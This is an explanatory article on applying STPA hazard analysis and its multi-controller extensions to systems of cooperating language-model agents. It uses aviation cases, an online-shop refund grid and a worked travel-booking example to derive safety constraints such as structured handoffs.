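# Hazard analysis of multi-agent language-model workflows

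## What the analysis examines in a system of agents

Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to work out in advance how a system, typically an aircraft, car or power plant, could cause harm. Researchers have only recently begun to apply it to the most advanced AI systems, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes, and most of that work examines one AI system at a time. Analysts using older methods mainly look for parts that might break. An analyst using STPA diagrams who directs whom and what information comes back, then looks for ways the directing could go wrong even if every part works.

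Hazard analysis suits software in which several AI agents pass work to one another. For example, one agent may delete a file that another still needs, and no log will show an error.

### Agents and how they connect

A language model by itself turns text into more text. An agent is a language model together with software that lets it act and observe the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides this software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input. The scaffold gives the model access to tools, memory and outside services. Together they sustain a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the model receives the result and plans again. Reid and colleagues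 count a system as an agent only if it has this loop. By "plan" they mean only output that would pass for planning if a person had produced it.

Agents form one system when the actions of one can change what another does or knows. The link between them may be a structured call between programs, a message in ordinary prose, or a folder that both can read and write. Agents can share a design, so ten running copies of one design, each with its own context, count as ten agents.

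A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task, a result or authority to another. Which handoffs a system contains depends on its arrangement, and three arrangements cover most cases:

- In a pipeline, agents work in stages, and each takes the previous agent's output as its input. One might read an insurance claim, the next check it against the policy, and the last draft the reply.
- An orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. The agents that carry out the parts are its workers, or subagents.
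- Peer agents work on the same task with none in charge of the others, often by editing the same files.

Real systems mix these arrangements. A worker can run a small pipeline of its own, and two workers under one orchestrator become peers once they use the same file.

### Accidents without a broken part

The traditional way to analyse a hazard is to take the system apart, ask how each component could fail and how often, and combine the answers. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, say this works only if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole, and have no feedback loops among them, and if their interactions can be studied pair by pair. Agents meet these conditions poorly. What a worker agent does depends on the words it receives, so a test on clear, complete instructions is weak evidence of how it will behave when an orchestrator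 gives it vague ones.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is the standard example of an accident caused by how components interact. During descent, the spacecraft's legs deployed as planned. The movement shook the footpad sensors, within the design limits, and they sent a momentary signal. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, stresses that every component performed exactly as its designers intended. Engineers could expect the false signal, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements.

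STPA describes this accident in terms of control. A controller is any person, agent or program that issues commands to something else and acts on feedback about it. Its process model is its picture of the thing it controls, which can be as simple as a thermostat's temperature reading or as detailed as a pilot's understanding of the flight. The lander's process model showed it on the ground while it was still in the air, and cutting the engines was the right command given that model. An orchestrator's process model includes its record of what information each worker has, what the worker has finished and whether the result is any good. All of this can be wrong even when every agent does its own job properly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems in general, where a loss can occur even when every component in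 the control loop is operating as it should.

### The four steps, with a car on a ferry

Leveson and Thomas also describe a simpler case from the coast of Washington State. A local car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices. Nobody could drive the disabled cars ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The handbook does not take the example further, but it is simple enough to analyze with the whole method.

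The analysis begins with losses and hazards. A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, in this case a stolen car, a stranded customer or a blocked ferry. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings, such as "the renter cannot drive the car when he needs to". Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint, which is that the renter must be able to drive the car when he needs to. "The device malfunctions" would be a poor hazard because it names only one part and one cause. It would have missed the ferries, where the device did not malfunction. For the same reason, "the model made something up" is a cause, and "the payment has gone to the wrong account" is a hazard.

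The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram with commands going down and feedback coming up. The anti-theft device sits above the engine, can send the command "disable", and receives two signals, whether the car is moving and whether the engine is on. Leveson and Thomas derive the necessary feedback from each controller's responsibilities. Because the device is responsible for stopping thieves, it needs a signal that distinguishes theft from other movement, but it has none. An analyst can see this gap in the diagram before considering any particular accident.

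The analyst then goes through the commands and looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a given context. There are four types:

- The command is missing. A thief tows the car away and the device leaves it fit to drive.
- The controller gives the command where it does harm. The device disables a car because a ferry is carrying it.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The device disables the car only after the thief has driven off.
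- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The device keeps the car disabled after the ferry has docked.

The last of these blocked the ferries, since a car that locked itself at sea but unlocked in port would have caused no trouble.

Leveson and Thomas hold that the four types are complete. A command for too much, too little or the wrong direction counts as a command given where it does harm, as does an orchestrator's assignment that is too vague for the worker to follow. The context in each entry must describe the actual conditions, whatever the controller believed at the time. An entry stays on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the method assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard also fails. Adding an agent to check another agent's work therefore removes no entries.

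The last step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a safe command might have no effect. The device received correct signals but interpreted them as theft because its process model did not allow for a moving floor. If the company added a button to release the car, a flat battery could keep the signal from arriving. Each scenario leads to a requirement, for instance that the renter's key must always override the lock.

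Leveson and Thomas give four reasons a controller's process model can be faulty: the feedback was wrong, the controller misread or ignored correct feedback, the feedback came late or never arrived, or the design had no channel for it. Each of these can happen in a handoff between agents.

### Why agents are awkward to draw

On an aircraft, the brake pedal carries commands and the wheel sensor carries feedback, so the two are easy to tell apart. Agents often write to each other in prose, which can blur this distinction. Suppose a worker returns this to its orchestrator: "The tests fail because the old settings file is still there. It should go." The message could be a report, a suggestion or an instruction. The channel doesn't indicate which, so the outcome depends on how the orchestrator interprets it. If the orchestrator deletes the file, the worker has in effect given an order to the agent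 above it.

The handbook can represent such messages, since its arrows stand for commands, feedback or other information. A command comes from a controller with authority and responsibility for a goal, and the power to trigger a response is not enough. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control act, but has no authority over it. The worker's sentence is therefore feedback, because the orchestrator is responsible for the task as a whole. But this describes the design, and the model may not behave accordingly. Leveson and Thomas warn that a control structure does not imply obedience, since a controller's command can be ignored. A language model can also obey a remark that nobody meant as a command.

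According to the handbook, it usually doesn't matter much if the analyst picks the wrong label. Someone who marks a command as feedback will skip it when listing unsafe commands, but will find the same problem when asking what happens if that feedback is late or missing. This should also hold for agents if the analyst asks both sets of questions about every prose link, treating it once as a report that may be false or late and once as an order that the receiver may carry out.

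Most agents both give and receive commands. An orchestrator takes instructions from a person and gives them to workers, and a worker commands the tools it uses. This dual role is ordinary. Aircraft automation, for example, takes commands from the crew and commands the brakes, and STPA places it in the middle of the diagram.

Pipelines and peers fit the vertical layout less well. Thomas says a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of it. The first agent in a pipeline usually affects the second without learning what happens to its output, so it makes a poor controller. A more accurate diagram often shows the stages side by side, exchanging information, with the person or program that set up the pipeline above them. Peers also belong side by side, and they act on the same files. The handbook notes that such parallel controllers can each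 assume the other is dealing with a problem. The basic four steps examine one controller's commands at a time, so two methods from aviation extend them to several controllers at once.

The remaining difficulty is that the diagram can change while the system runs, because an agent may start other agents in the middle of a task. Each new agent needs permissions, which Reid and colleagues observe should generally be a subset of its parent's, and someone has to govern it until it ends. There can be many such agents. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (rulestack, 2026), a developer's account, describes a single prompt to Anthropic's coding agent that ran for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived "teammate" agents accounted for about two thirds of the text it processed. That is one anecdote, and probably an extreme one, but drawing a separate box for each agent in such a system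 would be tedious.

The handbook recommends reducing clutter through abstraction, such as drawing "flight crew" before drawing two or three pilots. An analyst can likewise draw all the workers as one box and write down the rule by which the orchestrator creates them. But a single box hides how the workers affect each other, such as when two of them do the same job, so the analyst eventually has to draw them separately.

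### How common such systems are

Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups about their use of agents in mid-2026. Organisations had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. The main exception was coding, where commercial products start several agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. Office assistants acting for different employees could also interact by accident through a shared calendar, document or codebase. Some customer-facing systems worked in stages, with a router agent sending each query to a specialist agent. These systems typically handed off a query once, along with the whole original context, and often had only one agent active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The acknowledgements name ten people consulted on industry practice, so these findings are an informed impression of the market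 rather than a count.

It is consistent with a larger survey from the end of the previous year, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which drew on 306 practitioners and 20 in-depth interviews. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate them.

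Later figures show wider use of agents, but they don't show many more agents working together. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey from late August in which 40% of respondents from large organisations were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents were scaling coding agents. None of these figures separates agents that work together from agents that work alone. *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), from the research firm Forrester, does make that distinction. It reports that only a small minority of companies have agents in meaningful production, and that multi-agent systems at scale are "rarer still".

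The situation inside AI companies is different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, as of mid-August, agents in its research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. A growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once, including subagents started by other agents. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, measures the growth in usage by what it would cost at list prices. OpenAI is not a typical employer, and agents running at the same time do not necessarily exchange anything. Still, coding was already the exception in the mid-2026 consultations, and that exception is now large, at least at OpenAI.

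## Two methods from aviation for analysing several controllers at once

Accidents involving several controllers are most likely in overlap areas and boundary areas. Leveson's book on the theory behind STPA, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), takes this idea from Leplat's work on industrial accidents. In an overlap area, two controllers act on the same thing or must cooperate to perform one function, so their commands can conflict. In a boundary area, two controllers run separate processes that meet, and often nobody has decided who is responsible for the point where they meet.

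One iron and steel plant had frequent accidents at the boundary between its blast furnace and transport departments. A signal showing transport workers the state of the furnace had stopped working, and it stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. The loss of a Milstar satellite had a similar cause. The launch vehicle's software ran on wrong values from a load tape, and nobody had tested the software with that tape because each testing group assumed another had. Leveson cites Faverge's suggestion that the risk grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. If that holds for agents, two worker agents under one orchestrator should be easier to coordinate than two agents run by separate departments.

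Overlap contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 on approach to Bangalore. The pilot switched off his flight director, which is part of the automatic guidance, and assumed that the copilot would do the same. With both off, the autothrottle would have controlled the airspeed. The copilot left his on, so when the crew selected a lower altitude, the aircraft entered a different descent mode and came down short of the runway. Leveson also cites a steel industry study in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where activities overlapped, although these areas were only a small part of the total.

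### The Überlingen collision

In 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilot how to avoid them. The air traffic controller and TCAS gave opposite instructions. The Tupolev's pilot followed the controller, and the DHL crew followed TCAS. According to Leveson, the aircraft would have missed each other if both pilots had followed the same source, whichever it was. Whether it was safe to follow either source therefore depended on which one the other crew followed.

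In the control structure described in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004), the ground controller and TCAS both advise the pilot, but the controller is not told what TCAS has advised. The designers of TCAS knew this weakness might cause trouble and accepted it for technical reasons. They could require pilots always to follow TCAS when the two disagree. Leveson notes that this rule adds an unsafe control action to the list, since the analyst must now ask what happens when a pilot breaks it.

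The design of TCAS already partly addressed that question. If one aircraft's crew ignores the advice from its unit, the unit in the other aircraft is supposed to reverse the advice it gave. Leveson, writing two years after the collision, could not tell from press accounts whether the DHL plane's unit had failed to issue a reversal or its crew had failed to follow one.

Experts at MITRE, a research organisation, had earlier built a fault tree of TCAS for the US aviation regulator. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could produce it. MITRE's had nearly 300 boxes for a single hazard, a near collision in mid-air, and covered the pilot and the ground controller as well as the equipment. Leveson found that it omitted the factors behind the Überlingen accident, which her STPA of the same system included. She warns against making too much of this, because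 she knew about the accident when she did her analysis.

Her analysis also used STPA without either of the extensions below. Without them, an analyst can still write "while the other pilot is obeying TCAS" into the context of an unsafe control action, but has to think of it first. With many controllers there are many such contexts, and the two extensions offer a more orderly way to find them.

### STPA-Coordination

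In the 2017 MIT thesis *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, Johnson argues that when decisions depend on one another, safety results partly from coordination, and that existing methods gave analysts little help in examining it. Johnson's STPA-Coordination adds steps to STPA in which the analyst asks how poor coordination could lead to an unsafe command. To guide these steps, Johnson provides four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding.

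Each element gives the analyst a different question about the same pair of controllers. For authority, an analyst studying Überlingen would ask whether the pilot knew which instruction outranked the other. For communication, the analyst would find that TCAS had no channel to the ground controller. For predictability, the analyst would find that the DHL crew's manoeuvre was safe only if the other aircraft also did what TCAS advised. The same questions apply to a pair of agents. When two agents can both change a customer's order, the analyst can ask whose change stands if they disagree and how each agent learns of the other's change.

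Johnson tried STPA-Coordination on plans to bring unmanned aircraft into military and civil flight operations. It produced hazardous scenarios and recommendations beyond those in the official hazard analysis and requirements. Johnson also extended CAST, the counterpart of STPA for investigating accidents, and applied it to a 2003 friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot missile in Iraq. With the extended method, Johnson identified influences on the accident and made recommendations beyond those in the government's accident reports.

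Johnson calls these results promising, and they suggest that official analyses had paid too little attention to coordination. They are weaker evidence for the four cases and nine elements themselves, because the method's inventor carried out both studies and anyone who re-examines an accident with new questions will probably find something to add. A fairer test would give two teams the same system and the same amount of time, with only one team using the extension.

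Later studies have applied the method to teams of people and autonomous machines. Johnson co-wrote one of them, *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, *Safety Science*, 2025). In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) credit that line of work with showing that the method can model interactions between human and AI agents, including in air combat.

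Stensrud and colleagues, at Norway's defence research establishment, applied the method to a five-day course that certifies operators of drone swarms. Trainees took turns as mission operator, who assigns the drones their tasks, and vehicle operator, who handles launch, landing and batteries. They managed up to three drones at a time. The researchers used voice logs, system messages and debriefings, and looked closely at two sessions held on one day in February 2024. High winds cut one of the sessions short.

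They found coordination problems under all nine elements. Alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed the operators, who then missed cues or responded late. Operators were also unsure which sensor the drones would favour and whether a drone would keep to its assigned task. The finding closest to the problems of language-model agents was that operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a remark from a colleague, particularly while switching roles, and tasks started late as a result. Stensrud and colleagues recommend interface cues that mark the difference. Agents that write to each other in prose have the same problem, and a deployer could similarly have the software label each message as an instruction or as information. The label would help only if the receiving model acted on it, which the deployer would have to test.

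### STPA-Teaming

STPA-Teaming grew out of an attempt to describe what teams do. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, start from human crews, whose members trade roles, watch each other's work and take over from one another. Designers now want machines to do the same. The researchers describe any group of controllers along seven structural dimensions:

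- whether the controllers are people, machines or both
- whether one supervises the others or they are peers
- whether they cooperate or compete
- who is connected to whom
- whether they send messages, only observe each other, or merely predict what the others will do
- whether their roles are fixed or can change
- whether someone designed them together or they first meet in use

For example, two agents from different companies that negotiate a delivery date are both machines and peers, have partly opposed interests, and first interact after deployment. Two workers under one orchestrator usually differ from them in at least two ways, since their interests aren't opposed and they have interacted before deployment.

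Kopeikin and colleagues then name nine dynamics of collaborative control, or ways that controllers affect one another as they work. Their examples come from aerospace. The agent equivalents in the table apply the nine names to language models and do not come from their work.

| Dynamic | Possible equivalent among language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Two agents have the same up-to-date version of the client's request. |
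| Lateral coordination | Two peers agree directly which of them will take which case. |
| Mutually closing control loops | One agent changes a price, and another checks the website and tells it whether the change took effect. |
| Shared authority | Two agents can both send email from the same account. |
| Transfer of authority | An enquiries agent passes a customer to a billing agent, along with the right to grant a discount. |
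| Dynamic authority | An agent gains permission to write to a database once a person approves its plan. |
| Dynamic hierarchy | A worker takes charge of agents that were its peers a moment earlier. |
| Dynamic membership | An orchestrator starts a new worker halfway through a task. |
| Dynamic connectivity | An agent loses access to the channel through which the others send updates. |

The researchers classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, ranging from formation flying to drone light shows. They found examples of all nine dynamics, and more dynamics per interaction in systems still being designed than in those already in service. They caution that the sample does not represent all systems. If the pattern is real, designers are proposing systems with more of this kind of complexity than regulators have had to approve so far.

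Kopeikin's 2024 MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, turned the framework into a method. The analyst first marks the dynamics on the control structure, then searches for unsafe combinations of control actions, and finally uses the dynamics to explain how each combination could arise. The search covers gaps in authority, overlaps, transfers and mismatches. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA paper that summarises the method, describes a mismatch as one party having the authority to act while another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible party then has to monitor the other, an extra task the designer may not have planned for.

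### Listing the combinations

An unsafe combination of control actions is a set of commands by two or more controllers that is hazardous even if each command is acceptable alone. Kopeikin and colleagues search for unsafe combinations by listing every way the controllers can provide or not provide each of their actions. Two controllers with two actions each make four yes-or-no choices, which give 2^4 = 16 combinations. The analyst then checks whether each combination could lead to a hazard in some context.

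Suppose two agents, A and B, answer customers of an online shop. Each can issue a refund and each can send a replacement. A customer has received one broken item and is owed one remedy of either kind. The hazards are that the customer gets nothing and that the shop pays more than once. All sixteen combinations fit in a grid:

| | B does nothing | B refunds | B replaces | B does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
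| **A does nothing** | No remedy | Safe | Safe | Two remedies |
| **A refunds** | Safe | Two remedies | Two remedies | Three remedies |
| **A replaces** | Safe | Two remedies | Two remedies | Three remedies |
| **A does both** | Two remedies | Three remedies | Three remedies | Four remedies |

Four of the combinations are safe, one leaves the customer with nothing, and eleven cost the shop too much. In four of those eleven, each agent provides exactly one remedy, so either agent's log, read alone, would show a complaint handled correctly. The top left cell is the same kind of gap that kept the signal at the steel plant broken, since each agent may be expecting the other to help the customer.

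The verdicts hold only for this context. If two items had arrived broken and the customer were owed two remedies, the six cells marked "Two remedies" would become safe and the four marked "Safe" would become hazardous. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore end every entry with a "when" clause, as in ordinary STPA.

The analyst needs a separate list for timing. For two actions, one by each controller, either can come first, and the event that matters for each can be its start or its end, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 orderings. Suppose agent A runs a fraud check and agent B pays a refund. If the payment ends before the check ends, the shop may have paid a thief. If the payment only starts before the check ends, the result depends on whether the shop can still cancel the payment. The analyst can turn this into a safety constraint, such as requiring that no payment start until the check has ended.

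After listing the unsafe combinations, analysts can use the nine dynamics to look for possible causes. A double refund could result from poor cognitive alignment, if A has no information that B has already paid. It could come from a faulty transfer of authority, if B took over the case but A kept the right to issue refunds. It could also come from dynamic membership, if the orchestrator started B during the task without passing on the case history. Each cause needs a different repair. A shared payment record would fix the first problem, but only if both agents read it before they pay. Removing A's refund permission at the moment of transfer would work regardless of what information A had.

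### Keeping the list short

If *n* agents each have *k* actions, there are 2^(*n* × *k*) combinations of actions provided or withheld. Five agents with three actions each have 2^15 = 32,768 combinations. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about 546 hours, or nearly fourteen working weeks, and a sixth agent with three actions would multiply the work by eight. These figures don't include the different orders in which the actions could occur.

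Kopeikin addresses this problem with an algorithm that uses abstraction and automates part of the search. According to Neogi and colleagues, the researchers used scoping and abstraction together to list, refine, prune and prioritise the combinations. In other words, the analyst limits the search to the controllers and commands that matter for a hazard, starts with a coarse description, and adds detail where that description is not enough to decide.

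The shop example can illustrate the idea, although Kopeikin's own procedure may divide the work differently. The analyst first treats the two agents as one team and asks whether anyone issues a refund and whether anyone sends a replacement, which gives four cases. If the team does neither, the customer gets nothing. If it does both, the shop pays at least twice, regardless of which agent does what. These two judgements settle ten of the sixteen combinations. The other two cases, refunds only and replacements only, are safe if one agent acts and hazardous if both do, so the analyst has to examine their six combinations one by one. If five agents shared the same three actions, the first pass would have 2^3 = 8 cases.

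Scoping can eliminate even more combinations. If two of the five agents had no influence on the other three, the analyst could examine the groups separately, with 2^6 + 2^9 = 576 combinations. This works only if the groups are truly separate. Agents that never exchange a message may still read the same customer record or draw on the same budget, and an analyst who overlooks that link will discard the combinations that matter. Abstraction carries a similar risk, because wrongly dismissing a coarse case also dismisses every detailed case under it. Neogi and colleagues observe that refinement exposes unsafe combinations that a more abstract description would hide.

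### Tests on aircraft and crews

Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to crewed aircraft that work with uncrewed ones and found causes of accidents that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Bishop applied the method to an early-stage military design in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, another MIT thesis from 2024. Laser links between aircraft need a clear line of sight and precise pointing, so both aircraft have to cooperate to keep the connection. Bishop identified ways the aircraft could lose the connection through flawed coordination as well as broken parts, and derived recommendations for the design.

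These analyses of designs show that the method produces findings, but not how many of those findings would have led to accidents or how many dangerous combinations the analysts missed. The evidence also comes largely from one research group, since Leveson supervised Johnson, Kopeikin and Bishop. The Norwegian drone study is the main exception. None of the tests involved language models passing work to one another. Neogi and colleagues explicitly leave aside how to tell whether an AI system behaves as its designers and safety assessors intend, and what unintended things it might do.

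These methods are easier to use in aviation, partly because an aircraft has a limited set of commands that an engineer can list. An agent with access to a command line can do almost anything a computer can do, so the analyst has to invent categories such as "edit the file". Two edits may be compatible or may conflict, and a grid that records only whether each agent made an edit cannot distinguish these cases. This matters most for coding agents that share a codebase, and less for the shop, where the deployer can restrict the agents to a few defined actions. Narrow tools make the system easier to analyse as well as safer, which is a reason to prefer them where they are enough.

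Timing is also less regular among agents. A model may answer in seconds or work for hours, and agents can finish in a different order from one run of a task to the next. The analyst should assume that all eight orderings can happen unless the software prevents some of them, as a payment system does if it rejects refunds until the fraud check has ended. An instruction to "wait for the other agent" is not enough by itself to prevent any of them.

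Aviation also relies on people to handle what the analysis missed. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction, so the pilots had to work out a response themselves. A group of agents that runs overnight may have nobody to do this, so a combination missing from the analyst's list is more likely to go uncorrected.

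The nine dynamics come from human teams. Neogi and colleagues warn that knowledge about such teams will not transfer exactly even to teams of people and machines, and teams made up only of agents are less like human teams still. A pilot who takes over an aircraft brings years of training and usually some memory of the flight so far, whereas an agent that takes over a task has its general training and whatever text and records it can reach. If the sender leaves something out, the receiver may have no other way to learn it. However, the deployer can keep the exact text that passed between two agents, so an analyst can check what the receiver was told, which is seldom possible with a cockpit conversation.

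## A travel booking passed between two agents, analysed step by step

A contractor on a short-term job asks the company's all-purpose chatbot for a trip to Sydney next week for the AustCyber conference, with two nights at a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent, which buys a business-class ticket for a flight from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues invented this example to show what can go wrong when agents hand over work in plain text. They do not apply STPA to it, but it has few enough parts to analyse completely. The STPA analysis below is new and adds details that the example leaves out, such as a travel manager who sets the company's rules.

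The chatbot's request repeated the contractor's message almost word for word, but added the word "employee" to describe the contractor. The request gave no departure airport or fare class because the contractor had given none. The booking agent filled both gaps by treating the traveller as an executive leaving from head office. That assumption is usually correct at this company, and nothing in the request contradicted it.

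### Losses and hazards

The company can waste money, and the contractor can miss the conference. Three states of the system can lead to these losses:

- H1: The contractor has a booking that is no use, for example from a distant airport or on the wrong day.
- H2: The company has paid for travel that its rules do not allow.
- H3: The contractor has no booking when it is time to leave.

A ticket from the wrong airport might do no harm if the airline refunds it and other flights have seats, but the analysis assumes that neither is true.

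Reversing the hazards gives the first safety constraints. For example, the traveller must be able to use every booking. Leveson and Thomas also include constraints that limit the damage once a hazard exists. Here, if the contractor has an unusable booking, somebody must find out while there is still time to replace it.

### Who directs whom

The example describes only the contractor's message, the chatbot's request and the purchase. The other paths in this table are assumptions about an ordinary company. The table omits a hotel system because it would work the same way as the airline's.

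| Who directs whom | Commands | Feedback | What the feedback lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel manager directs chatbot | Instructions for filing travel requests | Log of requests filed | Details that travellers later had to correct |
| Travel manager directs booking agent | Fare rules, spending limit, permission to buy | Monthly list of bookings | Which details the agent supplied itself |
| Contractor directs chatbot | Request, change or cancel a trip | Confirmation after purchase | Questions before purchase |
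| Chatbot directs booking agent | Book, change or cancel a trip | Booking reference and price | Notice that a request is incomplete |
| Booking agent directs airline system | Search, hold a seat, buy, cancel | Flights, fares, ticket confirmation | Whether the ticket suits the traveller |

The booking agent is responsible for buying a ticket that the traveller can use, at a fare the rules allow. Its process model therefore needs the destination, the dates, the departure airport and the traveller's status. The request supplies the destination, but the chatbot forwarded the dates only as "next week", although it could have looked up the conference dates online. No path in the table supplies the departure airport or the traveller's status.

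The booking agent could have obtained both pieces of information by asking the chatbot, which could have asked the contractor. The example mentions no instruction to ask and no channel for asking, so the feedback path is missing.

A request for clarification is feedback, like a pilot's declaration of an emergency. It signals that the command is incomplete, and the answer is a fuller command. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one suitable channel, in which each message between agents has one of eight types, including "request", "query", "reject" and "failure", and can identify the message it answers. With these types, the booking agent could send back a query or a rejection instead of a booking reference.

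### Ten unsafe control actions

The table below assumes that contractors may fly only in economy.

| | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing | The booking agent does not buy a ticket when the contractor needs one and seats are running out. | H3 |
| 2 | Missing | The chatbot does not send a change request when the contractor has a ticket from the wrong airport. | H1 |
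| 3 | Given where it does harm | The booking agent buys a ticket from the head-office airport when the contractor is in another city. | H1 |
| 4 | Given where it does harm | The booking agent buys a business-class ticket when the traveller is a contractor. | H2 |
| 5 | Given where it does harm | The chatbot sends a request without a departure airport when the contractor is not at head office. | H1 |
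| 6 | Too early | The booking agent buys the ticket before anyone has established where the contractor will start. | H1 |
| 7 | Too late | The chatbot sends the request after the last suitable flight has sold out. | H3 |
| 8 | Wrong order | The booking agent cancels the old ticket before it has secured a seat on the right flight. | H3 |
| 9 | Stops too soon | The booking agent releases a held seat while the contractor is still answering a question. | H3 |
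| 10 | Lasts too long | The travel manager leaves permission to buy travel for the contractor in force after the contract has ended. | H2 |

Entries 3 to 6 describe what happened in the example, and the other entries describe what could happen in the same system on another day. The fourth type applies only to commands that last for some time, so entries 9 and 10 concern a held seat and a permission rather than a purchase, which is over at once.

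### Why both agents would pass their tests

Suppose a tester gives the chatbot the contractor's message and compares it with the request the chatbot files. The request is accurate, so the chatbot passes. The tester then gives the booking agent a made-up plain-text request, and the agent passes too because it buys a valid ticket to the right city on the right dates. The tester can't check whether the departure airport is right, because there is no real traveller behind the request.

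Checking real bookings would reveal the problem, but perhaps slowly. If the head-office assumption were right for 95% of travellers, a random sample of 20 bookings would have about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing no wrong airport.

Reid and colleagues warn of a "task verification gap", in which no agent checks the final output against the user's overall task. Adding such a checker would probably not have helped here. The contractor's message named Sydney, the conference, two nights and a nearby hotel, and a booking from the wrong airport can match all of these, so a checker with only that message would have had no reason to reject it.

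The fault to repair is in the requirements, because none of them obliged the booking agent to ask, and a new agent built to the same requirements could make the same booking. One could still argue that the agent failed, since a competent human travel agent would have asked. Reid and colleagues class this kind of gap-filling as a communication failure.

### Three loss scenarios

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts loss scenarios into four classes:

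- The controller had correct information and still gave the unsafe command.
- The information that reached the controller did not show the actual conditions.
- The controller acted safely, but the controlled process received something else.
- The controlled process received the right command and behaved unsafely anyway.

The wrong airport belongs to the second class. The contractor was in another city, but the booking agent's process model started with a default, departure from head office, and the agent received no information that corrected it. Leveson and Thomas warn specifically about controllers that assume a default value when feedback does not arrive. The default went uncorrected because the contractor did not mention a city, the chatbot's job was only to pass the request on, and the booking agent had no way to report that the city was missing.

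The booking agent could book the business-class fare even with correct information available, which would put the error in the first category. Suppose the company connects the agent to the staff directory, which lists the traveller as a contractor. The request contains the word "employee" and looks complete, so the agent never consults the directory. It then follows the travel manager's rule for executives correctly, but applies it to a contractor. Besides connecting the directory, the company must therefore require the agent to look up the traveller's status before it chooses a fare.

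A safe command can also go wrong on the way, as in the third class. The contractor notices the wrong airport in the confirmation and asks for a change. The chatbot tells the booking agent that the employee needs to leave from a different city. Because the message does not identify the existing ticket, the booking agent treats it as a new trip and buys a second ticket, so the company pays twice. The chatbot receives a new booking reference, just as it would if the change had worked.

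### The resulting safety constraints

These scenarios lead to six constraints:

- The booking agent must not buy a ticket until it has the departure airport, the dates and the traveller's status, each from a reliable source.
- If any of these is missing, the booking agent must tell the chatbot, and the chatbot must put the question to someone who can answer it.
- The booking agent must look up the traveller's status before it chooses a fare.
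- The contractor must see the airport, times and fare while a change is still free.
- A request to change a trip must identify the booking it replaces.
- If no answer arrives in time, the booking agent must alert the travel manager.

The last constraint is needed because, under the first, an agent waiting for information may wait until the seats are gone. This is entry 1 in the table of unsafe control actions.

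A form is one way to meet several of these constraints, but none of them mentions one. Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into a constraint, because the analyst may then overlook a better one.

### A form that stops the process

As a remedy, Reid and colleagues propose a structured handoff, in which agents pass each other data in a format fixed in advance. A program can then check that the data are complete. In their second version of the example, the chatbot fills in a form with fields such as departure airport, destination, departure date and cabin class, but leaves the departure airport and cabin class empty. The booking agent finds the empty fields, stops, and asks the chatbot to get the information from the contractor. It books only when the form is complete.

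An empty field in the form is easier to notice than a missing sentence, and the question it prompts is the feedback that the plain-text design lacked. Having ordinary software enforce the stop, for example by rejecting any purchase with an empty field, is more dependable than relying on the booking agent to notice the gap. Reid and colleagues list such programmed gates as an option.

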